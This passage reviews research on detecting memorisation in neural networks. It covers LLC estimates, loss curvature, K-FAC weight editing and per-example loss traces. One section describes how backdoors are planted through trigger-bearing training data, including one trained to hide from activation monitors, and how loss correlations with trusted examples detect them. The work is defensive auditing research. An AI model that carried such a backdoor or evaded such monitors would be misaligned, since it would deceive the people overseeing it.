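A higher LLC should therefore require more bits. This argument is informal, because a cell with the same volume as the low-loss region may not fit inside it. If the region is long and thin, for example, a cube of that volume sticks out on the steep sides. Urdshals and colleagues also extend the description-length principle to singular models with a more rigorous result. They prove that a code exists whose excess length is $\lambda\log n$ plus smaller terms, but the proof does not concern any practical method of compression.

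For each saved checkpoint, they found the smallest number of rounding values that kept the rise in loss to 0.5 or less. Over a wide range of checkpoints, this requirement rose linearly with the LLC estimate, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. The fits leave out some of the checkpoints, and Urdshals and colleagues did not use any after step 90,000, because training appeared to have become unstable. Other methods gave less tidy results:

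- When they set the range of the rounding values by the largest weight instead of choosing it to minimise the loss, the linear fits were worse.
- When they replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with higher LLCs were mostly harder to compress, but for the 6.9-billion-parameter model the relationship levelled off late in training.
- When they removed attention heads at random, the results were too irregular to compare with the LLC.

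Both the LLC estimate and the difficulty of compression increase during training, so a high correlation within one training run is not surprising. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting compressibility against the training step gives curves similar to those for the LLC. The number of steps would therefore predict compressibility nearly as well in these runs, and it requires no extra computation, whereas one LLC estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU. A stronger test would compare models with the same training time but different LLCs.

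Ordinary sharpness may also explain part of the correlation. With the strong pull used here ($n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=300$), directions with curvature well below 10 contribute to the LLC estimate roughly in proportion to their curvature, as they do to the Hessian trace. Small rounding errors also raise the loss in proportion to the trace. The models' tolerance of Gaussian noise should follow the trace most directly, but it had a more complicated relationship with the LLC than their tolerance of rounding did, which goes against this explanation. Urdshals and colleagues suspect that changes in the size of the weights during training caused the more complicated relationship.

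Even a perfect correlation would not make the LLC a measure of memorisation. A language model needs bits for grammar, facts and reasoning as well as for the passages it can recite, and the total does not show how many go to each. The LLC of the Pythia models rose while they got better at predicting text, but Urdshals and colleagues did not measure how much text the models had memorised at any checkpoint.

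The compression test is also insensitive to small amounts of memorised text. Suppose rounding destroys a model's memory of 1,000 tokens in a sample of a million, raising the loss on each of those tokens by 5. The average loss rises by 0.005, a hundredth of the permitted increase. A model could therefore pass the test at a given level of compression whether or not it could recite those 1,000 tokens.

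### Changes without a transition

Since no absolute LLC value marks memorisation, an auditor with saved checkpoints might look for changes in the LLC instead. The grokking curves suggest that this could work, but in those experiments the validation loss already showed when the transition happened. Without the validation loss, the auditor would need to know that other causes do not produce equally large changes in the LLC.

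In May 2026, one researcher tested this on toy models of superposition, which are tiny networks that compress several features into two dimensions. The effective rank of these networks' weight matrix can jump suddenly from about 1.81 to 2. Of 20 runs that differed only in their random seed, about a quarter had a clean jump. In those runs, the LLC was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run. But when the researcher changed the sparsity of the features so that no jump occurred, the LLC drifted about three times as much as in the standard setting. The features also emerged early in training, well before the jump in rank.

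The test was about how networks form internal circuits, not about memorisation, and nobody else has replicated it. Lakkapragada had also struggled to link the LLC to transitions in 60 such networks. One method of detecting transitions gave a positive relationship between the change in free energy and the time between transitions, while another gave a negative one.

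## The curvature of single examples and of the average loss

An LLC estimate usually describes a whole network, but researchers can measure curvature for one example at a time. They have found that the loss on a memorised example is unusually sharp. This seems to contradict the finding that the weights supporting memorisation lie in the flattest directions of the average loss.

### How averaging hides a sharp example

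Suppose a network is trained on 10,000 examples and has memorised one of them using a direction in parameter space that doesn't affect the loss on any other example. If the loss on the memorised example has a curvature of 100 in this direction, the average loss has a curvature of 100/10,000 = 0.01. In a second direction, the loss on every example has a curvature of 1, so the average loss does too. The average loss therefore has 100 times less curvature in the first direction than in the second, even though the loss on the memorised example has 100 times more.

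In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) use this argument to reconcile the two groups of findings. They write that the sharp directions of single examples largely cancel in the average. However, they approximate the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, to which no example can contribute negative curvature, so averaging dilutes each example's contribution rather than cancelling it.

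The argument depends on the example being rare. If the training set contained 100 copies of it, its direction would have an average curvature of 1, the same as the shared direction. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the Pythia models, updates from other training data worked against heavily repeated sequences more than against rare sequences that the models had also memorised. One would expect this if the rare sequences used directions that little other data affects.

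The trace and the largest eigenvalue, the two standard Hessian measures, also respond differently to memorisation. If the network had memorised 1,000 examples, each in its own direction with curvature 100, the trace would rise by 10. The average curvature in each new direction would be at most 0.01, so the largest eigenvalue would probably not change. A rise in the trace can have many other causes, however, and the trace cannot be used to identify the memorised examples.

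### Curvature with respect to the input

Much of the evidence that memorised examples are sharp comes from curvature with respect to the input rather than the parameters. Input curvature measures how the slope of the loss changes as an image's pixels change and the network stays fixed. For a model that predicts $wx$ with loss $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$, the curvature is $x^2$ with respect to the parameter $w$ and $w^2$ with respect to the input $x$. At $w=2$, the input curvature is 4 for every example, while the parameter curvature is 0.01 for an example with $x=0.1$ and 100 for one with $x=10$.

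Input curvature depends only on the function the network computes, so rescaling the layers does not affect it. Chen and colleagues' bounds link the two kinds of sensitivity only through inequalities, so a network's parameter curvature does not determine its input curvature.

In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) score every image in a training set by its input curvature, measured as the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the input Hessian. To estimate this sum, they randomly shift each pixel up or down by 0.001, measure how much the gradient changes, and average over ten shifts. They repeat this throughout training and average the results.

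To test the score, they gave a known share of the images wrong labels and trained a ResNet-18 until it had memorised them. The table gives the AUROC for telling the mislabelled images from the rest. Confident Learning is an existing method that uses the predictions of networks trained on other parts of the data to look for label errors.

| Labels changed | MNIST, curvature | CIFAR-10, curvature | CIFAR-10, Confident Learning | CIFAR-100, curvature | CIFAR-100, Confident Learning |
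|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.924 | 0.909 | 0.831 |
| 4% | 0.999 | 0.955 | 0.934 | 0.883 | 0.853 |
| 10% | 0.999 | 0.929 | 0.934 | 0.843 | 0.846 |

Curvature works best for finding mislabelled images when few labels are wrong. When 10% of labels are wrong, it does slightly worse than Confident Learning on both CIFAR datasets. Garg and colleagues do not claim that it is the best method for this task.

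They also compared their scores with Feldman and Zhang's counterfactual memorisation scores and found a cosine similarity of 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. These values don't establish a strong correlation, because cosine similarity is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers. If one method gives two examples scores of 1 and 2 and another gives them 2 and 1, the cosine similarity is 0.8 even though the methods rank the examples in opposite order.

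The images with the highest curvature scores provided more convincing evidence. When Garg and colleagues trained without weight decay, 36 of the top 60 in CIFAR-100 and 45 of the top 100 in ImageNet belonged to pairs of identical images with different labels. A network must either memorise tiny differences between the two images or get one of them wrong, and the counterfactual scores had missed these pairs. Duplicates with the same label did not stand out, so input curvature may miss text or images that a model has memorised through repetition.

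An auditor who has only the finished network cannot average curvature over training, and would therefore have a less reliable score than the one in these tests. Input curvature rose until the network began to overfit and then fell, because the network became so confident that small changes to an image hardly affected its loss. The same effect makes confident networks look flat in Qiao and Wang's construction. Agreement with the counterfactual scores also declined late in training, especially without weight decay.

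### Removing flat directions from a language model

Merullo and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire studied parameter curvature averaged over many examples. They wanted to rank all the directions in a weight matrix by curvature, which is impossible to do exactly in a large model because the Fisher information matrix is too big. For a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix, it has $10^{12}$ entries.

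They used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). Let $a$ be the list of numbers that enters a weight matrix $W$ for one token, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the numbers that come out. The gradient with respect to $W$ is then the product $ga^\top$. K-FAC treats $a$ and $g$ as if they were statistically unrelated, so that the Fisher matrix splits into two much smaller ones:

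$$F \approx G \otimes A, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top], \quad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top].$$

For the matrix above, $G$ and $A$ together have only 2 million entries. Let $u_i$ be an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, and $v_j$ an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu_j$. Here $\lambda$ is again an eigenvalue, not the LLC. The direction $u_iv_j^\top$ in the space of weight matrices then has curvature of approximately $\lambda_i\mu_j$.

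The edit writes $W$ as a sum of these directions and deletes the ones with the lowest curvature, keeping a chosen share of the total curvature. For example, if $G$ has eigenvalues 3 and 1 and $A$ has eigenvalues 4 and 1, the four curvatures are 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. Keeping 60% of that total leaves only the direction with curvature 12.

Merullo and colleagues applied this 60% rule to two weight matrices in each of three layers of OLMo-2 7B. They gave the model 64 tokens from each passage it had memorised from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested whether it could produce the last eight tokens of famous quotations, and measured its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on ordinary text.

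| Edit | Training passages recited (%) | Quotations recited (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.04 |
| Low-curvature directions removed (K-FAC) | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.84 |
| Small singular components removed (SVD) | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.49 |
| Selected weights removed (BalancedSubnet) | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.59 |

BalancedSubnet uses a list of memorised passages to learn which weights to remove, and it worked much less well on the quotations, which were not on the list. The K-FAC edit doesn't need a list to choose directions, although Merullo and colleagues used known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit. The edit also did some damage to ordinary text prediction, since the rise in perplexity corresponds to an increase of about 0.18 in the average loss.

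The edit based on singular value decomposition (SVD) makes the role of curvature less clear. It removes the components that contribute least to the weight matrix and uses no information about the loss, yet it reduced recitation about as much as the K-FAC edit did. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the large components may happen to coincide with the high-curvature directions, but they did not test this directly. The K-FAC edit had a clearer advantage in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with 10% wrong labels. Both edits reduced the share of wrong labels that the network reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%, but the network then gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabelled images after the K-FAC edit, compared with 58.9% after the SVD edit. The K-FAC edit also raised validation accuracy from 67.0% to 71.7%.

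Dilution may not be the only reason memorised passages use flat directions. Merullo and colleagues estimated the curvature from about 20 million tokens, whereas the model trained on 4 trillion, so most rare passages would not have been in the sample. A model that can recite a passage is also usually confident about it, and a token that the model predicts with a probability close to 1 adds almost nothing to the Fisher matrix.

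### The cost to arithmetic and factual recall

The edit did not affect only memorised passages. The table gives scores in per cent for OLMo-2 7B before and after it.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 |
| Factual questions (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 |
| Trivia questions without a source text | 78.0 | 64.8 |
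| Trivia questions with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |

In one mathematics problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original model, word for word, but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Factual recall fell most for the rarest kinds of fact. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, barely changed.

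Low average curvature along a direction shows that few of the sampled inputs depend strongly on it. This can be true of a direction used for a recited passage, a rare fact or a precise method for adding numbers, so low average curvature alone does not identify memorisation. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorised arithmetic problems or calculated the answers with specialised weights. They also do not claim that the edit permanently erases memorised text, since further training may bring it back.

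### Random images and wrong labels

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea in a small network where they could compute each layer's Fisher matrix exactly. They trained a ResNet-20 to 100% training accuracy on two versions of CIFAR-10, one with 500 additional images of random noise with random labels and the other with wrong labels on 10% of the ordinary images. They then kept only the part of a layer's weights that lay in its highest-curvature directions.

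In the experiment with noise images, keeping about 45 directions in the first layer was enough for nearly full accuracy on the ordinary training and test images. Accuracy on the noise images was under 30%, compared with 10% for guessing. In the last layer, accuracy on the training, test and noise images rose together as more directions were kept. Bernstein and colleagues infer that the network represents ordinary and noise images in the same way by that layer.

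An earlier experiment by Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, supports this explanation. They took networks that had memorised wrong labels, reset one layer at a time and retrained it using only correctly labelled images. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. The earlier layers must already have made these images look like members of the wrong class. But the location of memorisation seems to vary between architectures, since Merullo and colleagues got their best results in the vision transformer by editing the first and last layers together.

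The results for wrong labels also depended on which images Bernstein and colleagues used to compute the Fisher matrix. In a convolutional layer near the end of the network, a matrix computed from correctly labelled images separated mislabelled images from correctly labelled ones, and the edited network gave the true label for many of the mislabelled images. When the matrix also included mislabelled images, the separation was weaker, and across the whole network it broke down. An auditor who does not know which labels are wrong cannot limit the matrix to correctly labelled images.

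The simple calculation that assumes separate directions fits noise images better than mislabelled ones. Bernstein and colleagues calculated how much each image contributes to each direction of the first layer's Fisher matrix. Ordinary images dominated the high-curvature directions and noise images dominated the low-curvature ones, while mislabelled images contributed in the same proportion to every direction. One likely reason is that a photograph of a cat labelled "truck" still has the edges and colours of a cat, so the first layer processes it like any other photograph.

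The noise images shared some directions with one another instead of each having its own. Bernstein and colleagues computed a Fisher matrix from a single image and removed its steepest directions from the network. Removing nine directions for one noise image lowered average accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%, but accuracy on ordinary training images stayed at 100%. In the network trained with wrong labels, the same procedure left accuracy on the mislabelled images as a group at 99.8%. After its own directions were removed, a mislabelled image was less likely to keep its training label than a correctly labelled image was, and it returned to its true label more often than it kept the wrong one.

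A linear model in the same paper suggests why removing flat directions can also destroy useful knowledge. The model has $n$ training examples with noisy labels, $r$ informative features, and $d$ irrelevant features with variance 1, which it uses to memorise the noise. If one could delete exactly the weights on the irrelevant features, the expected squared error on new data would fall by the variance of the label noise times

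$$\frac{d}{n-r-d-1}.$$

With $n=1{,}000$, $r=10$ and $d=100$, the factor is about 0.11. In practice, an editor has to find the irrelevant features from the data. An informative feature with variance below $1+\sqrt{d/(n-r)}$ (about 1.32 here) mixes with them, so deleting the flat directions also removes part of that feature. OLMo-2 may have lost the rare facts through a more complicated form of the same problem.

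Removing flat (low-curvature) directions can also improve generalisation. Bernstein and colleagues trained small transformers on a fixed set of regression tasks until the models had memorised those tasks and become worse at new ones. Removing low-curvature directions from one feed-forward layer recovered about half of the lost performance on new tasks, but the same edit in any other layer made performance worse. They describe all these results as an exploration of small networks and warn that the pattern may change in larger ones.

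### Copying in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. If it trains on few images for long enough, it may reproduce those images. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked whether input curvature can reveal this without generating thousands of images and searching them for copies.

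They trained separate models on between 128 and 4,096 ImageNet images, and others on photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. With 128 training images, 99.8% of the generated images were copies after 150,000 steps. With 2,048, the share never exceeded 0.57%.

The average input curvature of the training images rose with the share of copies, but it began rising before any copying occurred, so it could not mark the start. In the face models, a better sign was the difference in average curvature between training and held-out images, which was small at first and grew when copying began to accelerate. In the ImageNet models, the loss on held-out images kept falling throughout, so it did not indicate copying. The relative difference in curvature did peak, but only when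 copying was already common.

The results for single images were much weaker. The images that a model copied usually had higher average curvature than those it did not copy. But once a model copied every training image, an image's curvature did not predict how many copies of it the model produced. Input curvature could therefore help to identify a model that copies training images, but not to rank those images by how often they are copied.

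Sule and colleagues compute a number for each image and then average the numbers, so their average avoids the dilution described above. Averaging Hessians before measuring their size would dilute parameter curvature in the same way. If each of 10,000 examples has a curvature of 100 in its own direction, orthogonal to the others, the average squared size of their Hessians is 10,000, but the squared size of the average Hessian is 1.

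Sule and colleagues propose defining the memorisation of a single image counterfactually, by comparing how likely a model is to generate the image with and without it in the training data. They prove an upper bound that depends on the image's distance from its nearest neighbour and on its input curvature in a model trained without the image, but an auditor normally has only the model trained with it. The bound also contains a constant that can grow with the size of the training set, and they call the result a plausibility argument.

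Curvature also seems to detect only some kinds of memorisation. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) uses it to find the parts of a generated image that a model has copied exactly. The method does not detect memorised concepts, such as a celebrity's appearance or an artist's style, because these are spread over the whole image.

### What low average sharpness can miss

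A low average sharpness cannot rule out memorisation. In the case with 10,000 training examples, memorising 20 of them in separate directions, each with curvature 100, would raise the Hessian trace by 0.2 and probably leave the largest eigenvalue unchanged. Ordinary training runs could easily differ by more than that. If the network is very confident about the memorised examples, even the curvature of their individual losses may be low. Wen and colleagues' memorising network was exactly as flat as one that had learned the rule.

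Training a network to be flatter does not necessarily protect its training data. *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2023) found that sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) improved generalisation but made it easier to tell which examples a network had trained on. Such membership tests do not measure memorisation directly, but they exploit the same kind of dependence on single training examples. Finding memorised items requires a measure that keeps the losses on different examples separate, as the per-example LLC and the loss variance do.

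## Whether LLC methods can flag memorised examples in an audit

The sampler used to estimate the LLC can also record the loss on each example. Researchers have used these records to look for mislabelled images, planted text and hidden triggers.

### Scoring every example from one run

The per-example LLC replaces the average loss in the LLC estimator with the loss on a single example. If $\ell(z;w)$ is the loss on example $z$ at parameters $w$, the score is

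$$\hat\lambda(z) = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell(z;w)] - \ell(z;w^*)\big),$$

where the average runs over the parameters that SGLD samples near the trained ones, $w^*$. The sampler still follows the training loss, so one run is enough for every example. After each step, the experimenter computes and stores the loss on all the examples of interest. Averaging the scores over the whole training set gives back the ordinary LLC estimate.

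The stored losses can be summarised in several ways. Suppose an auditor follows three examples for four steps (real runs use hundreds or thousands).

| Example | Rise in loss at each step | Average rise | Variance | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 1 |
| B | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 1 |
| C | 1.0, 0.2, 0.2, 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0 |

C's loss rises the most on average, so C has the highest per-example LLC. Its loss also has the highest variance and moves independently of A's, while B's loss rises and falls with A's. Researchers have built a detector on each of these properties.

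A quadratic loss shows why memorised examples should have a high per-example LLC. The network in the previous section memorised one of its 10,000 training examples in a direction that doesn't affect the loss on the others. The loss on that example has a curvature of 100 in this direction, but averaging over the training set reduces the curvature to 0.01. This hides the example from the Hessian of the training loss, but it also lets the sampler move far in that direction. With $\beta = 1/\log n$ and a pull of $\gamma = 1$, the memorised example's loss rises by about 4.2 on average, which gives a per-example LLC of about 4,580. In a direction where every example has a curvature of 1, the sampler barely moves, and each example has an LLC of about 0.5.

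Despite its name, the score is not an LLC in Watanabe's sense. The trained parameters need not minimise the loss on any one example, so a score can be negative. The score also depends on the sampler settings. In the example, raising $\gamma$ to 100 cuts the memorised item's score to about 490.

### Mislabelled images

*Interpreting Complexity*, a post from April 2025, introduced the per-example LLC and tested it on MNIST. The experimenters gave 10% of the training images wrong labels and trained a ReLU network with 256 hidden units until it fitted nearly all of them. The mislabelled images had clearly higher per-example LLCs than the others. Recording 1,000 steps for 3,000 images took about 30 seconds on a MacBook.

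A linear regression on the loss traces, which record the rise in each image's loss at every step, identified mislabelled images with an accuracy above 0.95. If one image in ten was mislabelled in this test, calling every image normal would have scored 0.90. The precision is more informative, since 96% of the images flagged were mislabelled. However, training the regression required a list of images known to be mislabelled, which an auditor would not have. The auditor also could not reuse a regression from another run, because traces are comparable only when they come from the same sampled parameters.

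On MNIST with its original labels, misshapen and ambiguous digits had the highest scores and generic-looking ones the lowest. The scores did not correlate with the loss before sampling, so they measure something other than how badly the network did on each image. They do not show whether the network had memorised the odd digits, because it might have classified an ambiguous 7 correctly, by a narrow margin, without ever training on it. Feldman and Zhang's counterfactual method could settle this by training networks without each digit, but the post has no such comparison.

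In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) ran a larger test with a different score, the variance of each example's loss during sampling. These variances form the diagonal of the loss kernel, which is the covariance between the losses on every pair of examples. They trained the image classifier Inception-v1 on ImageNet with 1,000 mislabelled images. The average loss variance was 2.138 for mislabelled images and 1.112 for normal ones, and the variance detected mislabelled images with an AUROC of 0.958. They did not report how well the training loss alone would have detected them. If the network still had a slightly higher loss on the wrong labels, a single forward pass might have found many of them.

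This result is often relevant to discussions of the LLC, but loss variance estimates a different quantity. Added up over the training set, the variances estimate $2\nu/\beta$, where $\nu$ is the singular fluctuation, so the variance for one image is a single term in that sum. The LLC comes from the average rise in loss. To see how the two can differ, suppose the loss on an example has slope $g$ and curvature $h$ in some direction, and the sampler moves along it with Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$. Then

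$$\text{average rise} = \tfrac12 h s^2, \qquad \text{variance} = g^2s^2 + \tfrac12 h^2 s^4 .$$

An example with a slope of 2 and no curvature has a per-example LLC of zero, but its loss variance is 0.04 when $s=0.1$. Single examples can have such slopes even at a minimum of the training loss. The AUROC of 0.958 is therefore evidence only for loss variance. The per-example LLC might have done better or worse on the same images. Adam and colleagues also caution that the generalisation error that involves $\nu$ is not directly related to memorising wrong labels, so the theory supports the test only intuitively.

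The sampler can also create patterns in the losses. At some settings, noise in the last layer raises or lowers the loss on all images with the same label together. Adam and colleagues recovered the labels perfectly after 10 SGLD steps on an untrained network, which cannot have memorised anything. When the pull $\gamma$ was small, images whose losses moved together tended to have similar colours, while with a large $\gamma$ they tended to belong to related categories. Before treating a cluster of traces as evidence of memorisation, an auditor should check that the cluster is absent from an untrained network.

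### Planted text in a small language model

*Interpreting Complexity* also contains the closest thing to a test on text that a language model has memorised. The experimenters fine-tuned a GPT-Neo model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and added several sequences with an unusual ending. They trained the model until, by their account, it had memorised these sequences. The post lists scores for 11 texts.

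| Text | Per-example LLC | Loss before sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence followed by "RASP" ten times | 363.9 | 5.41 |
| Sentence followed by encoded text | 322.8 | 10.12 |
| Sentence followed by binary digits | 317.8 | 7.33 |
| Sentences about getting a 3D-printed gun through airport security | 269.9 | 4.94 |
| Seven ordinary stories | 169.5 to 217.1 | 4.30 to 6.44 |

All four planted texts scored above 250 and all seven ordinary ones below 220. A random ordering would have a 1 in 330 chance of putting the four on top, so the separation is unlikely to be luck if the list is representative. But seven ordinary texts give little information about the false-alarm rate. A cut-off that wrongly flags 35% of ordinary stories would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the seven. The experimenters also chose the cut-off after seeing the scores.

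Three of the planted texts end in strings that look nothing like a children's story. The fourth is ordinary English and had the lowest score, so high scores might reflect strangeness rather than memorisation. The experiment had no control set of equally strange strings that the model had never seen. The post acknowledges that methods based on the gradient of each example's loss can also find these conspicuous sequences. It argues that sampling should work better on subtler ones, because gradients shrink towards zero as training converges, but it does not test this.

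The losses before sampling are also hard to reconcile with memorisation. A model that can recite a sequence gives each of its tokens a high probability, so the loss should be close to zero. If the figures are averages per token, a loss of 10.12 is nearly as bad as the 10.8 that would come from guessing uniformly from GPT-Neo's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model may have memorised only the endings, or the losses may be on another scale, but the table does not show that the model could reproduce any of the four texts.

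*Memorization Sinks* (2025) suggests that results on conspicuous sequences may not carry over to natural text. It compared artificial planted sequences, known as canaries, with natural passages repeated in the training data. One method of locating the neurons responsible for memorisation worked very well for removing the canaries but much less well for removing the repeated passages. The model learned the repeated passages at the same time as it improved on new text, and the mechanisms for the two may not be cleanly separate. A detector that looks for an isolated, fragile mechanism could also work less well on repeated natural passages.

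There is some evidence that memorisation is also fragile for text that was not planted. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) disturbed several language models with noise and compared their attention-head activity with that of the undisturbed models. The activity recovered less on memorised sequences than on others. This supports the idea behind the per-example LLC, but the result is a difference between groups of sequences, and an auditor needs to classify single passages.

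### Backdoors and trusted examples

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) used the correlations between losses to look for inputs that a model processes in an unusual way internally, even when the output looks fine. They tested this mainly on backdoors. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding training examples that contain a trigger, such as a faint pattern on an image, so that the trigger later produces a response the attacker chose.

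The auditor needs the model's weights and a set of trusted examples, but not the original training data. Part of the trusted set guides the sampler and the rest serves as a reference. For each new input, the method tracks the loss on the model's own answer and correlates it with the losses on the reference examples. A low correlation is a warning sign. The reasoning is that normal inputs depend on the same parameters as the trusted examples, while a backdoor must use directions in parameter space that hardly affect normal performance, or ordinary testing would reveal it. Adam and colleagues had proved the extreme case, in which two groups of examples that depend on separate weights have zero covariance.

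Keenan and colleagues scored defences for image classifiers on a scale where doing nothing gets 0.5 and stopping a fully successful attack without reducing normal accuracy gets 1. With 5% of the training images poisoned, their best method for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. With 0.1% poisoned, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59. They set each detector's threshold to maximise its score on the test inputs, which an auditor could not do.

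The results for language models are AUROCs, which do not depend on a threshold. The best rival is the method with the highest AUROC among four that examine the model's internal activations.

| Model and trigger | Correlation with trusted examples | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag in the prompt | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.834 to 0.972 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed tag in the prompt | 0.987 to 0.992 | 0.825 to 0.976 |
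| Gemma 2 2B, user's biography describes a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Gemma 2 2B, backdoor trained to hide from activation monitors | 1.000 | 0.910 |

These results are strong, but a backdoor differs from ordinary memorisation because it is a rule that the model learns from many poisoned examples and applies to new inputs. At a 5% poisoning rate, CIFAR-10 has 2,500 poisoned images that all follow the same rule. A memorised passage may depend on a single document, and the model's general knowledge of English also helps to predict it, so its loss could correlate well with the losses on trusted text. The triggered replies in these tests were also always the same hostile sentence, which anyone reading the output would notice. Keenan and colleagues say their framework could cover memorisation, but they did not test this.

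The trusted set could also be a problem, because an auditor would have to know that the trusted texts were not memorised, which is part of what the audit is meant to find out. In one image test, 50 trusted examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. When 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger as the test inputs, the AUROC of that version of the method fell from 0.997 to 0.878.

### Passages that a large model can recite

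No published study appears to have tested the per-example LLC on passages that a large language model recites word for word. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that researchers have applied LLC methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a model with 9 billion, so size alone does not explain the gap. Those studies measured whole models or their components. Ji, Wang and Sun themselves studied how 144 components of Pythia-1B contribute to matching brackets.

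Their work also gives a reason to doubt scores from large models. With the standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull back towards the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the pull. Ji and colleagues avoided the problem by changing one component at a time and staying within a region where the predictions hardly changed. Without such a limit, the loss on a passage may rise because the sampler has damaged the model's general ability to write English.

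Another difficulty is that repeating a passage can lower its score. In the quadratic example, putting 100 copies of the memorised item in the training set raises the curvature of the average loss in that item's direction from 0.01 to 1. The sampler then moves much less in that direction, and the item's score falls from about 4,580 to about 50. Yet repetition makes verbatim memorisation more likely, and Xiong and colleagues describe evidence that the increase is more than proportional to the number of copies. If real models behave like the example, the passages that a model reproduces most readily could score lower than rare ones it has barely memorised.

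The effect also depends on which text the sampler uses. Nobody would run it on trillions of tokens, so a memorised passage would usually be missing from the sampling data, however often it occurred in training. Only the pull would then limit the sampler's movement in the passage's own direction, and the score would be inversely proportional to $\gamma$.

### What an audit requires

An auditor needs the model's weights and enough computing power to train it for hundreds of steps, because the sampler uses gradients. Access through a commercial interface is not enough. The auditor also needs the training data or a list of suspect texts, because these methods can only score passages the auditor already has. For a mislabelled image, the auditor also needs the label used in training. Tracking the model's own answer, as Keenan and colleagues do, removes the need for that label only if the model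 still gives the memorised one.

The auditor must fix the cut-off before looking at the results. A cut-off of 250 worked for one GPT-Neo model with one set of sampler settings, but it has no meaning for another model. Keenan and colleagues suggest choosing a cut-off that flags, say, 5% of the trusted examples. This controls false alarms only on inputs that resemble the trusted examples, and an unusual document that the model hasn't memorised may not resemble them.

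The hardest requirement is to distinguish memorised examples from rare or difficult ones. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, show what this would involve by training small transformers on an artificial language with 60 words and a known grammar. Specifying a six-word sentence takes 35.44 bits if every word is equally likely and 20.93 bits for someone who knows the grammar. A model that has learned only the grammar can save 14.51 bits per sentence, so any further saving on training sentences must come from memorising them. The largest model eventually saved well over 14.51 bits per training sentence while getting worse on unseen ones. English has no known grammar of this kind, so an auditor has to estimate how well a model would predict a passage if it had not seen it.

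Planting text before training provides a suitable control. *Apertus* (2025) describes open language models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters whose training data included passages from Project Gutenberg books, repeated between 1 and 128 times, while other passages were withheld. When the models were given openings of 50 to 5,000 tokens, overlap with the true continuation stayed at the level of the withheld passages, however often the text had been repeated. The paper credits a training method that leaves some tokens out of the loss, so that the model never learns a complete passage. An LLC test could use the same design with a model trained with the usual loss on all tokens, and compare the scores of planted and withheld passages from the same books so that how unusual the text is could not explain a difference.

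### Extraction, membership inference and compression

Extraction is the most direct test of verbatim memorisation. An auditor checks whether the model continues a passage word for word, which requires only access to the model and a copy of the text. A long match is strong evidence of memorisation, provided that unseen passages rarely match, as in Cooper and colleagues' comparison. Failure to match is weaker evidence that the model has not memorised the passage, because the most likely word at each step may differ from the text at just a few points. According to Xiong and colleagues, sampling continuations at random nearly doubled the leakage in one study compared with always taking the most likely token.

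In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri measure partial memorisation by counting how many of the next $n$ tokens in a training passage are not the model's first choice. They report that about 90% of training sequences are partially memorised and that standard extraction does not recover them. Their method needs the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some commercial interfaces provide. But a low count may only mean that the passage is predictable, not that the model memorised it.

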